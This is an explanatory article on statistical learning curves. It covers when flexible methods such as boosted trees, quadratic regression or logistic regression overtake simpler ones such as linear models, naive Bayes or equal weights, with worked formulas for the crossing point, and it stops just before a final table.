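# How many observations flexible prediction methods need before they beat simpler models

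## What does it mean for a flexible method to overtake a simple one?

Predictive modelling uses cases with known outcomes to build a rule for predicting unknown ones. For example, a hospital may have the ages, blood pressures and scan results of a few hundred past patients, and know which of them died within six months. An analyst fits a rule to these training data and wants to know how well it will predict outcomes for new patients. Performance on the training data is a poor guide, because a flexible enough procedure can reproduce every outcome in them, even those due to chance. Analysts therefore set some cases aside as test data, fit the rule without them, and then measure how well it predicts their outcomes.

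A flexible method has far more freedom than a simple one in how it fits the data. The simple method often predicts new cases better when observations are few, but the flexible one often overtakes it when they are plentiful. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces research on this reversal back to the 1970s and notes that some of the literature calls it the scissor effect.

### Simple models and flexible learners

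A simple model estimates few quantities from the data, or none. Equal weighting, the extreme case, puts the inputs on a common scale, gives each a plus or minus sign based on prior knowledge, and adds them up. Linear regression estimates one weight per input and predicts with the weighted sum. Logistic regression, used for yes-or-no outcomes, also estimates one weight per input but passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. In the natural sciences, the simple model is often a set of equations with a few constants that the researcher calibrates to a particular river or molecule.

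A flexible learner can fit many shapes of relationship between the inputs and the outcome. For data in tables, most practitioners use methods built from decision trees. A tree sorts cases into groups by a series of questions about the inputs ("older than 62?") and predicts the average outcome in each group. A random forest grows hundreds of trees on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. Boosting methods, such as the popular XGBoost and CatBoost, build trees one after another, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones. Kernel methods, such as the support vector machine, predict a new case from its similarity to the training cases. Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and may have thousands of weights or many more.

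Regularisation, which penalises or restricts a fit so that it follows the sample less closely, blurs the boundary between the two groups. Ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a linear regression, computes the weights as (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs and y the outcomes. Ridge regression computes them as (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. The two agree at λ = 0. As λ grows, the weights move towards zero and vary less from one sample to the next. Limiting the depth of a tree has a similar effect.

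The best amount of regularisation depends on the number of observations, so Viering and Loog recommend choosing it anew for every training size. In the benchmark reported in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026), 127 graduate students instead fitted six kinds of method to business datasets with all settings held fixed. As a result, on small training sets the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, shrank every weight to zero and predicted the average outcome for every case. Almost any flexible learner will overtake a linear model in that condition, so the sample size at which it does so is weak evidence about linear models in general.

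### Where the error comes from

If the score is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the expected error on new cases splits into three parts:

expected squared error = noise variance + approximation error + estimation error

The noise variance, σ², is the part of the outcome's variance that no model could predict from the given inputs. Approximation error is the error that would remain even with unlimited data because the model cannot express the true relationship, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Estimation error comes from fitting the model to a finite, noisy sample. A more flexible model usually has lower approximation error but higher estimation error, because a small sample contains too little information to distinguish reliably among many candidate rules. More data reduces only the estimation error.

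Textbooks often use bias and variance instead of approximation and estimation error. For ordinary least squares, bias equals approximation error and variance equals estimation error, but Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, show that they can differ for other methods. When they let a decision tree grow deeper on a synthetic problem, its bias fell to zero after depth six, although even the best possible tree still missed part of the true relationship. This can happen because bias describes the average of the trees fitted to many different samples, and that average can have a shape that no single tree can take. Brown and Ali also separate out an optimisation error, which arises when a procedure stops short of the best fit to its sample. It can count as part of the estimation error when methods are compared by sample size.

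A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Let the outcome have a variance of 100, of which 50 is noise. The best linear model misses a further 10 because the true relationship bends (this nonlinear signal is written γ²), while a flexible learner can express the relationship fully. Suppose that with n training observations the estimation error is 600/n for the linear regression and 3,000/n for the flexible learner. Their expected squared errors on new cases are then:

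| Training observations | Linear regression | Flexible learner |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.0 | 110.0 |
| 100 | 66.0 | 80.0 |
| 240 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| 6,000 | 60.1 | 50.5 |

With 50 observations, the flexible learner does worse than always predicting the mean, which would give an error of 100. With 1,000, the flexible learner is clearly the better choice.

Many studies of yes-or-no outcomes report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that doubles everyone's predicted risk keeps its AUC but does badly on squared error. The three-part split does not carry over to AUC term by term, but usually part of the shortfall still shrinks as data accumulate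 and part of it stays.

### Learning curves and the crossing point

A learning curve plots a model's error (or accuracy) on new cases against the number of training observations. A single training sample may give an unusually good result by chance, so the curve should show an average over many samples of each size. Analysts approximate that average by repeatedly drawing random training sets from their data and scoring each fitted model on the cases left out. Neural network researchers often use the term instead for a plot of error against training time.

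Many measured curves roughly follow the form a·n^(−b) + c, where c is a floor and b controls how fast the curve approaches it. The students in Ding's benchmark produced 1,648 such fits, and in 77.7% of them the formula accounted for more than 80% of the variation in error.

Two error curves cross when the one that starts lower levels off at a higher error. In the table above, the linear regression improves little after a few hundred observations because its error is already close to 60, the sum of its noise and approximation error. The flexible learner's error starts much higher but keeps falling towards 50. The curves meet at 240 observations. This is the crossing point, n*, the number of training observations above which the flexible learner predicts new cases better than the simple model. Neither a ranking at one sample size nor an average over all sizes shows where the curves cross, which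 is why Viering and Loog criticise such averages. In the comparison they find most convincing, the curves of logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 datasets.

Real curves do not always show the crossing in the textbook drawing. One dataset in Ding's benchmark records visits to a shopping website, and the task is to predict a purchase. With error measured as 1 − AUC, boosted trees have a lower fitted floor than logistic regression, as expected (0.062 against 0.111). But the fitted curves also put boosted trees ahead at 100 observations, with an error of about 0.17 against 0.27 for logistic regression. If the two methods cross on this dataset at all, they do so below the smallest training set tested.

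Pretraining, which means training a model on other data first, can also remove a flexible method's disadvantage when there are few observations. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, a pretrained neural network, predicted loan defaults with an AUC of 0.700 at 750 observations, compared with 0.673 for logistic regression.

More data can also increase a method's error. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested the learning curves of about two dozen common methods on 72 classification datasets. About 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that error rose somewhere along the curve or that the gains from more data failed to diminish steadily. Forests and boosted trees rarely had such curves. Linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple classifier, often did, with a peak in error where the number of observations roughly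 equals the number of inputs. An ill-behaved curve can cross another method's curve more than once, in which case no single n* describes the pair.

Yan and colleagues also ran a selection procedure that starts all candidates on tiny training sets and discards the weakest in each round. When it started at 16 observations on a group of methods whose curves often cross, it missed both the best method and the runner-up about 80% of the time. Starting at 59 observations helped considerably, which suggests that many of the crossings in that group come very early.

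### Three different "sample sizes needed"

Researchers often say that a method needs a certain number of observations without saying what for. *Development and external validation of a machine learning model*, a study of complications after brain haemorrhage, left out neural networks because its 228 patients were too few to train them reliably, but included a random forest and XGBoost. "Too few" could refer to the crossing point or to either of two other quantities that researchers describe in much the same words.

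One of these is the size at which a method comes close to its own best performance, regardless of how other methods perform. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, call it the saturation point, beyond which the curve stays within a small chosen distance of its limit. Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, looked for a size of this kind, the point of diminishing returns in AUC, for four algorithms on 16 clinical datasets.

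The other is the sample size at which a method's optimism becomes small. Optimism is performance on the training data minus performance on new data, so it measures how much developers would overstate a model's performance by testing it on the training data. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) took this approach in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, which compared five techniques on simulated patients modelled on three clinical cohorts. Readers can trust the reported accuracy of a model with little optimism, but that model may still predict less accurately than another.

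The invented pair from the table shows how much the three sample sizes can differ. The crossing point is 240 observations, but the flexible learner comes within one unit of its own best error only at 3,000, more than twelve times as many. For ordinary least squares, optimism is roughly twice the estimation error. If the same holds for the flexible learner, its optimism falls to one unit only at 6,000 observations. The corresponding figures for the linear regression are 600 and 1,200. Someone with 1,000 observations who reads that linear regression "needs 600" and the flexible learner "needs 3,000" will probably choose the linear regression and get an error of 60.6 instead of 53.0.

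The opposite mistake is also possible. If the linear model's approximation error falls from 10 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the crossing point moves from 240 to 24,000 observations, while the flexible learner still saturates at 3,000 and loses its optimism at 6,000. Between 6,000 and 24,000 observations, the flexible learner is stable and its apparent accuracy is close to its true accuracy, but the linear regression is still slightly better.

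*The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* describes a similar case, in a simulation study on deciding which injured patients need a trauma centre. In the American registry, logistic regression gave stable results from 25 events per free parameter (25 patients with the outcome for every quantity the model estimates), while XGBoost needed 1,000 to do so. Logistic regression was clearly better on the smaller training sets, and at 1,000 the two hardly differed. It would therefore be wrong to cite 1,000 as the point where XGBoost starts to beat logistic regression.

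The notation is also unsettled, because Ding uses N* for two different quantities. In the scaling benchmark, N* is the number of rows a method needs to reach a fixed error of 0.15 in 1 − AUC. It is 148 for boosted trees on the shopping data and 16,539 on a table of telephone customers who may cancel. Two months later, *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) used the same symbol for a crossing point.

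That later study compares trained methods with small language models that predict from a plain-English description of each row. The language models receive no training on the table, so their learning curve is flat, and a trained method overtakes them where its own curve drops below that line. Boosted trees overtook them within the available data on all but one dataset. The lasso, ridge regression and the support vector machine each had at least one dataset on which they would never overtake the language models, however many rows were added. Asking the language model for a probability instead of a yes or no raised its AUC by a median of 0.04, so a trained method needs more rows to overtake it, even though the data and the trained method are unchanged. The sample size at which one method overtakes another therefore depends on the two methods, how each is set up and the measure used to score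 them.

Whether and when a flexible method overtakes a simple one also depends on the task. In the Swedish registry of the trauma study, the median difference between XGBoost and logistic regression was zero at every training size. *Evaluating predictive modeling algorithms to assess patient eligibility for clinical trials* applied the same methods to hospital records for three trials. For one trial, support vector machines beat random forests on small training sets, reaching an AUC of up to 0.71 with 60 patients, but the random forest improved to 0.81 at 171 patients and then leveled off. For the other two trials, both methods reached their maximum AUCs, 0.96 and 0.99, with about 3% of the patients, while logistic regression, the simple model, needed about 20% to catch up.

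## How can the crossing point be calculated?

When both methods are ordinary least squares regressions, a few lines of algebra give the crossing point. The calculation uses the number of parameters in each model, the noise variance σ² and the nonlinear signal γ². For methods with no fixed number of parameters, the calculation is rougher and gives an order of magnitude at best.

### Two least-squares models

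Suppose a linear model with p parameters (one weight per input plus a constant) is fitted to n training observations. Least squares projects the n outcomes onto a space with p dimensions. The noise has variance σ² in each of n directions, and the projection keeps p of them, so the noise variance in the fitted values totals pσ², or σ²p/n per observation. Predictions for new cases have about the same noise variance as long as n is much larger than p.

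The linear model also misses the nonlinear signal γ². The missed part disturbs the estimated weights too, because least squares treats a bend in the relationship like any other deviation from the line. The linear model's excess error (expected squared error minus σ²) is therefore about

γ² + (σ² + γ²)p/n.

Now take a flexible model with q parameters that can express the true relationship exactly. It has no approximation error, so its excess error is about σ²q/n. At the crossing point the two are equal:

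γ² + (σ² + γ²)p/n = σ²q/n

Multiplying by n and collecting terms gives γ²n = σ²(q − p) − γ²p, and dividing by γ² gives

n* ≈ (q − p)σ²/γ² − p.

In the invented example where the two methods' curves met at 240 observations, p = 10, q = 60 and σ²/γ² = 5, so this formula gives n* = 50 × 5 − 10 = 240.

For a more realistic case, take 10 inputs and an outcome with variance 1. Noise accounts for 0.65 of that variance, the best linear model captures 0.30, and curvature accounts for the other 0.05. The linear model has 11 parameters. A full quadratic model adds 10 squares and 45 products of pairs of inputs, for a total of 66 parameters. The crossing point is 55 × (0.65 / 0.05) − 11 = 704 observations. At 200 observations, the excess error is 0.09 for the linear model and 0.21 for the quadratic model. At 5,000, it is 0.052 for the linear model and 0.009 for the quadratic.

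| Inputs | Linear model (p) | Full quadratic (q) | Nonlinear signal (γ²) | Crossing point (n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 0.05 | 704 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 0.025 | 1,419 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,326 | 0.05 | 16,524 |

Halving the nonlinear signal doubles the crossing point. Going from 10 to 50 inputs raises it more than twentyfold, because the number of products grows with the square of the number of inputs. Without noise, the formula gives a negative number, so the quadratic model predicts better as soon as there are enough observations to fit it.

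The formula works only when n is well above q. Near n = q, least squares estimates become very unstable and σ²q/n is far too low. If the columns of both models behaved like normally distributed variables, a better approximation would divide by n − q − 1 and n − p − 1 instead of n, and the crossing point in the first row would move from 704 to 782. That error is tolerable for a planning figure, but it gets worse when the nonlinear signal is strong, because n* then falls towards q.

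The assumption that the flexible model is correct matters more. Suppose the quadratic terms remove only 0.03 of the simpler model's 0.05 approximation error, because the true curves are not quadratic. The quadratic model then still has an approximation error of 0.02, and the crossing point rises to about 1,200. If the quadratic terms removed none of the error, the quadratic model would never beat the simpler one.

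### The wrong model can predict better than the true one

Below n*, the linear model is wrong and still predicts better than a model of the correct form. Statisticians knew this long before anyone compared regressions with neural networks. Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), in *Comparing the Predictive Powers of Alternative Multiple Regression Models*, considered a true model with t parameters and a misspecified one with m. They write P² for the share of the outcome's variance that a model would explain in the whole population, and recommend the true model if

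P²ₜ − P²ₘ > (1 − P²ₜ)(t − m)/n.

If the outcome variance is 1, the left side is γ² and 1 − P²ₜ is σ². The condition then becomes n > (t − m)σ²/γ², which is the formula above without the final −p. For the 10-input example, it gives 715 instead of 704.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) quotes a version of the same result from *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models* (Wu, Harris and McAuley, 2007). A linear regression that leaves out some relevant inputs predicts better than the full regression if the number of omitted inputs times the noise variance σ² exceeds the sum of squares of the part of their contribution that the remaining inputs cannot reproduce. This sum grows roughly as nγ². Shmueli concludes that the smaller model tends to do better when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are weak, the inputs are highly correlated, the sample is small, or the omitted inputs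 vary little.

Of these factors, correlation between the inputs has the least obvious effect. Suppose an outcome depends on two inputs with variance 1, the second input has a weight of 0.2, and the noise variance is 0.65. If the inputs are uncorrelated, omitting the second loses 0.2² = 0.04 of the variance, and including it improves predictions from about 15 observations. If their correlation is 0.9, the first input accounts for most of the variation in the second, so the loss shrinks to 0.04 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.0076 and the crossing point rises to about 85 observations. At a correlation of 0.99, the crossing point is about 800. Both models are linear, so the better model can change with sample size even without curvature.

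Shmueli argues more broadly that researchers try to minimise bias when they want to explain something, but should minimise bias and variance together when they want to predict. Predicting new data better than another model is therefore poor evidence that a model is the true one.

Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, extends the result from regression to a general class of parametric models fitted by maximum likelihood. The narrow model fixes one parameter that the wide model estimates. Hjort proves that in large samples the narrow model gives more precise estimates as long as the parameter's true value is within κ/√n of the fixed value, where κ/√n is the wide model's standard error for that parameter. The same limit applies for estimating a mean, a median or another smooth function of the parameters.

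Hjort's example compares two models of lifetimes, the exponential distribution and the gamma distribution, which reduces to the exponential when its shape parameter equals 1. For this pair, κ is 1.245. If the true shape is 1.1, assuming an exponential distribution gives better estimates than fitting the gamma until n = (1.245/0.1)², or about 155 observations. If the true shape is 1.05, the limit is 620. This advantage applies only to estimates. A 90% confidence interval computed from the narrow model contains the truth less than 90% of the time unless the narrow model is exactly right or the extra parameter has no bearing on the estimate.

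### Can a significance test find the crossing point?

Analysts don't know γ² in practice, and many would test whether the extra terms are statistically significant. With one extra parameter, this test is too strict. Hjort calculates that when the two models are equally precise, a test at the 5% level detects the misspecification only 17% of the time. An analyst who waits for a significant result will often keep the narrow model well past the crossing point.

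With many extra parameters, the bias reverses. In the quadratic example, the quadratic model only just predicts as well as the linear model at 704 observations, but a joint 5% test of all 55 curved terms would be significant well over 90% of the time. At 400 observations, the test would still usually be significant, even though the linear model would predict clearly better. Even proof that a relationship is curved therefore doesn't establish that adding the curved terms will improve predictions.

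For prediction, Hagerty and Srinivasan propose keeping the larger model if the F statistic exceeds 2 − m/n. F compares the improvement in fit per extra parameter with the noise variance, and averages close to 1 if the extra terms are useless. At the crossing point, the useful signal raises that average by about 1, which explains a cut-off near 2. Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for choosing models, also amounts to a cut-off of 2 when there is one extra parameter. Hjort suggests a cut-off of 1 for that case, while the usual 5% test uses 3.84.

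None of these cut-offs is reliable near the border. Akaike's criterion picks the narrow model 84% of the time when that model is exactly right and still 65% of the time at the border. Wu and colleagues, who built a strategy from confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, also note that the decision is difficult.

### How regularisation and sparse targets lower the threshold

The analyst can shrink the estimates of the extra terms towards zero instead of leaving the terms out or estimating them freely. Suppose the 55 curved terms in the example are uncorrelated and contribute equally. Leaving one out adds γ²/55 to the excess error, and estimating it by least squares adds σ²/n. These amounts are equal at the crossing point of 704 observations. At that point, shrinking each estimate halfway towards zero halves the error from the curved terms, which reduces the total excess error from 0.061 to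 0.035. With the ideal amount of shrinkage, which changes with n, the quadratic model is better than the linear one at every sample size, so there is no crossing point.

Hjort finds the same for one extra parameter, where the ideal weighted average of the narrow and wide estimates is always better than either. The ideal weights depend on how wrong the narrow model is, which can never be estimated precisely near the border. Hjort therefore estimates the weights from the test statistic Z, the estimated departure divided by its standard error. The wide model gets a weight of Z²/(1 + Z²) and the narrow one gets the rest. Because estimated weights are noisy, a regularised flexible model can still lose to a simple one on a very small sample. But a large n* computed for plain least squares is a poor guide to when a well-tuned penalised model will overtake a simple one.

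The crossing point is also lower when the target uses only a few of the candidate terms. If only 5 of the 55 curved terms matter and the analyst knows which, q is 16 and the formula gives 54 observations, which is too close to q to take literally. If the analyst has to find them with a method such as the lasso, then in theory each useful term adds about as much estimation error as 4 ordinary parameters, where 4 is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates. The five terms then count as 20 parameters, and the crossing point is somewhere around 250, about a third of the original figure.

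### Learners with no fixed form

In forests, kernel methods and neural networks, q grows with n because these methods can add detail with more data, rather than relying on a fixed list of terms that contains the true relationship. How fast their error can fall depends on how smooth that relationship is.

Statisticians measure smoothness by a number β, roughly how many times one can differentiate the function and still get a bounded result. With β = 1, the function has a limited slope but may have kinks. With β = 2, its slope also changes at a limited rate, which rules out kinks. Higher values mean gentler curves, which a method can estimate more reliably between observations.

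A simple construction shows how smoothness and dimension combine. Scale all d inputs to run from 0 to 1, cut the space into small cubes with sides of length h, and fit a separate low-order polynomial in each cube:

1. There are h^(−d) cubes, so the number of parameters is proportional to h^(−d) and the estimation error to h^(−d)/n.
2. Within a cube, a function of smoothness β departs from the best polynomial by at most an amount proportional to h^β. The squared approximation error is proportional to h^(2β).
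3. Smaller cubes reduce the second error and raise the first. The two balance when h is proportional to n^(−1/(2β+d)).
4. At that size, both errors are proportional to n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this rate is minimax, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for every function of the given smoothness. Stone's earlier paper, *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, gives conditions for a result of this kind, including that the inputs are spread over the whole d-dimensional region with no empty parts.

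Write the flexible learner's excess error as C·n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where C is a constant. If the linear model's own estimation error is small enough to ignore, the curves cross where this equals γ²:

n* = (C/γ²)^((2β+d)/(2β))

For β = 2 and C/γ² = 20, the formula gives:

| Inputs (d) | Error falls as | Crossing point (n*) | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.80) | 42 | 2.4 times |
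| 10 | n^(−0.29) | about 36,000 | 11 times |
| 20 | n^(−0.17) | 64 million | 64 times |

This rapid increase is the curse of dimensionality. As the number of inputs grows, even a large sample leaves most of the space far from any observation. Halving γ² doubled the crossing point with a fixed quadratic model, but with 20 inputs and no fixed form it raises n* 64-fold, as the last column shows. Greater smoothness offsets the effect. If β were 10 instead of 2, with C unchanged, the 20-input crossing point would drop to 400.

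C, however, depends on the number of inputs, the noise, the smoothness and the bound on the derivatives. Stone's theorem fixes only the exponent. The table holds C/γ² at 20 in every row to isolate the effect of that exponent, so it is unsuitable for planning a study with 20 inputs. The rate also describes the hardest function of a given smoothness. Many real targets depend mainly on a few inputs or on a sum of simple effects, and a method that exploits this can do much better. *How Much Data is Enough?* (Thompson, 2026) predicts crossings in biomedical data from another kind of structure, how quickly signal strength falls across patterns of correlated measurements.

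### When both models have the same number of weights

In the least-squares formula, the error curves of two models with p = q never cross. But Ng and Jordan (2001) showed in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* that the curves of two classifiers with the same form can cross if their weights are estimated differently.

Ng and Jordan compare logistic regression with naive Bayes. Naive Bayes first estimates how each input is distributed within each class, for example how often patients who died had a fever and how often survivors did. It then combines these estimates as if the inputs were independent within each class. In the versions they study, both methods classify by comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Logistic regression chooses its weights jointly to separate the classes, without assuming independence. This makes it the more flexible of the two, although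 it usually serves as the simple model in comparisons with other methods.

With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error no higher than that of naive Bayes, because it converges to the best linear classifier and naive Bayes converges to some linear classifier. With d inputs, logistic regression may need a number of observations proportional to d to come near its limit, while naive Bayes can come near its own with a number proportional to log d. If the number of inputs rises from 10 to 1,000, the number of observations needed grows a hundredfold for logistic regression and threefold for naive Bayes.

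The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each quantity separately, as a simple average. The chance that one such average is off by more than a given amount falls exponentially with the number of observations, so keeping all of the roughly 2d averages accurate takes only about log d observations. Their errors could still add up over the d inputs, but the typical score also grows in proportion to d if a fixed share of the inputs carries information about the class. Small errors in the averages then rarely push the score across the threshold. This argument fails if only a handful of inputs are informative.

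Ng and Jordan compared both methods on 15 datasets from a public repository, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each into training and test data. They report strong support for two regimes, with naive Bayes ahead at first and logistic regression ahead later. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, dispute the reliability of that pattern, citing their own simulations and experiments. The theory allows for this disagreement because it gives growth rates but not the constants needed to calculate n*, so the crossing could fall below the smallest sample tested or above the largest.

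Later work gives stronger support for the difference in speed than for the crossing. Ng and Jordan's proof assumed that logistic regression directly minimises the number of misclassified cases, but software fits it with a different loss function. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, obtained the same log d and d rates for that loss function and for more than two classes. They also trained both classifiers on image features from pretrained neural networks. Naive Bayes approached its final accuracy faster in every setting, but they report a crossing for networks pretrained on labelled images, not for every network. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) draws the usual practical lesson that naive Bayes is likely to beat logistic regression only on small samples.

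### Counting the cost in bits

The minimum description length principle replaces parameter counts with a cost in bits. Imagine sending someone the outcomes in a dataset when they already have the inputs. One can first send a model and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. A richer model takes more bits to describe but leaves less to correct. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the expected total, leaving out a part that is the same for all models, as

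L + n·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D is the average number of extra bits per outcome that its imperfect predictions cost. The richer model gives the shorter message once

n > (L_rich − L_simple)/(D_simple − D_rich).

If a richer model takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per observation, it becomes worthwhile at 20,000 observations.

L can be measured even for a neural network, whose number of weights would be a poor guide to L. Marty and colleagues train the network on increasingly large samples and add up its excess loss on the next observations until its performance levels off. L is the area between the learning curve and its final level, and a model is simple in this sense if a network learns it from few examples.

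Adding up past losses gives a different threshold from comparing current errors. For a regression with normal noise, the accumulated extra loss from estimating parameters is about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter. In the 10-input example, the quadratic model's 55 extra parameters add 27.5 × log₂ n bits to the total description of the data, while its better fit reduces the total by 0.053 bits per observation. Its description is therefore shorter only from about 6,500 observations, although it predicts better from about 700. Someone who chose the model with the shortest description would keep the linear one far too long if the aim were prediction.

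Marty and colleagues instead use the account to forecast which features a single network will rely on. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's colour indicated the right answer in 75% of the images, and its shape did so in all of them. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, which is easy to learn, and those trained on more relied on shape.

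In a second experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so predictions based on shape could be at most 85% accurate. Colour and a pattern of pixels at the edge of the image together gave the label exactly. The pattern showed how to interpret the colour, but a network had to memorise 100 such patterns to use it. Networks used shape at intermediate sample sizes and switched to the patterns when data were plentiful. Such a switch raises accuracy on similar images but lowers it on images where the patterns have different meanings.

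The researchers then varied the noise in the labels, the reliability of the colour and the number of patterns. For each version, they used the description lengths to calculate the dataset size at which the switch should come, and compared it with the size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. The calculated and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. However, the calculation gives a sudden switch, while the networks changed over gradually. All the networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Measuring L requires enough data for a network to finish learning each feature, which an analyst with a small dataset does not have.

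## When is it better not to estimate weights at all?

Linear regression has been the simple model in most comparisons so far, but it needs more data than a model whose weights are fixed in advance. For more than half a century, psychologists have debated whether to estimate weights or fix them, and investors face a similar choice whenever they divide money among assets.

### Weights chosen without the data

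Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model proper if its weights come from optimisation, as in ordinary regression, and improper if they come from elsewhere, such as intuition or a random number generator. The best-known improper model gives equal weights, also called unit weights, to standardised predictors (rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Correlation weighting uses the data a little more, weighting each standardised predictor by its own correlation with the outcome without correcting for overlap between predictors. As with naive Bayes, estimating each quantity separately keeps the estimates fairly stable.

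At the University of Oregon, Dawes predicted how faculty would rate 111 psychology graduate students from a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Regression weights fitted to half of the students gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings of the others. Unit weights reached 0.48. The table shows this correlation between predictions and outcomes for three of the tasks that Dawes reports:

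| Task | People | Predictors | Human judges | Random weights | Unit weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression predicted better only in the first task, where 78 patients per predictor left almost no estimation error. The Illinois data had 9 students per predictor, and the Oregon half-sample had about 18. The Oregon comparison is weak evidence on its own, because a correlation measured on about 55 students has a standard error of more than 0.1.

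For each task, Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of weights, giving each weight the correct sign but a random size. On average, even these random weights predicted better than the human judges.

Another of Dawes's examples predicts happiness by subtracting how often a couple argue from how often they make love. Among 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated 0.40 with their self-rated happiness, although neither count predicted happiness significantly by itself. A later study of 28 couples in Texas found a correlation of 0.81.

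### Why the exact weights matter so little

Dawes explains these results by a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. If two predictors X and Y are standardised and uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80, even though they reverse the predictors' relative importance. The unweighted sum X + Y correlates 0.95 with X + 2Y, so if X + 2Y is the best possible prediction, X + Y explains 90% as much variance.

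When the predictors are positively correlated, accuracy depends even less on the exact weights. At a correlation of 0.5, X + Y keeps 96% of the explained variance, because a person who scores high on one predictor usually scores high on the other. At a correlation of −0.5, it keeps only 75%. Getting the sign of a weight wrong reduces accuracy much more than getting its size wrong. With uncorrelated predictors, X − Y correlates −0.32 with the best prediction, so it tends to predict in the wrong direction.

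In Dawes's account, the signs of unit weights come from experts, who are good at choosing and coding predictors but bad at combining them. Unit weights therefore rely on prior knowledge even though they are not estimated from data. The argument for using them is much weaker when nobody knows whether a predictor is positively or negatively related to the outcome, as with a set of unfamiliar laboratory measurements.

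A still simpler rule uses one predictor and ignores the rest. The take-the-best heuristic chooses between two options using the most valid predictor on which they differ. In an example from Dawes, 43 loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, linear models about 78%, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone 80%. The models and the ratio differed by about one firm, so the example shows at most that the other predictors added little.

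By the arithmetic above, if two predictors are uncorrelated and the second should get less than about 0.41 times the weight of the first, dropping the second loses less than weighting both equally. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how unequal the predictors are. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) compared simple rules with state-of-the-art regression methods on 60 real datasets. Equal weighting routinely outperformed the regression methods, especially on small training sets. No simple rule predicted well on every dataset. At least one did on nearly every dataset, but an analyst with few observations still has to guess which one.

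### How many observations per predictor?

Dawes put the threshold at 15 or 20 observations per predictor, citing earlier simulations, and noted that it depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors correlate. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, set it much higher. They drew calibration samples from large real and synthetic datasets, derived competing sets of weights from each sample, and tested them on the full dataset. As quoted in the blog post *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"*, they advise against using regression coefficients unless the error is extremely small by social-science standards or there are more than 100 observations per predictor.

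The blog post objects that the full dataset included the calibration sample, so some of the test cases were not new. But this overlap should favour regression, which fits the sample most closely, and it matters little in a large dataset. The post's better objection is that Dana and Dawes give a blanket rule without explaining it. Fixed weights are an extreme form of regularisation, so whether they help depends on how large their bias is.

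Nelson (2018), in the Vanderbilt University dissertation *Simpler Isn't Better*, partly repeated Dana and Dawes's simulations, but restricted the population parameters to a range he considers very plausible for the social sciences. Within that range, equal and correlation weights could perform quite differently from how Dana and Dawes had described. Nelson concludes that researchers should keep using ordinary regression except in the very rare case where they have strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters are related.

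Both studies compare the same methods, so their results disagree because they sampled from different populations. Ayres (2020), in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights*, varied one likely cause, how much the predictors differ in their correlation with the outcome. Each of the ten simulated populations had four predictors, and the samples had 150 or 200 observations. Equal weights outperformed regression only where all four predictors had the same correlation with the outcome, 0.30. At 150 observations, they explained 18.9% of the variance in that population, and regression explained 17.4%. When two predictors correlated 0.20 with the outcome and two correlated 0.40, equal weights still explained 18.9%, but regression explained 23.2%.

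Ayres did not test small samples, but the n* formula for least-squares models can fill the gap. Turning an equally weighted sum into a prediction takes two estimated quantities, a slope and a constant, while regression on four predictors takes five. The variance that equal weights give up takes the place of γ². For predictors that correlate 0.3 with one another, the formula gives:

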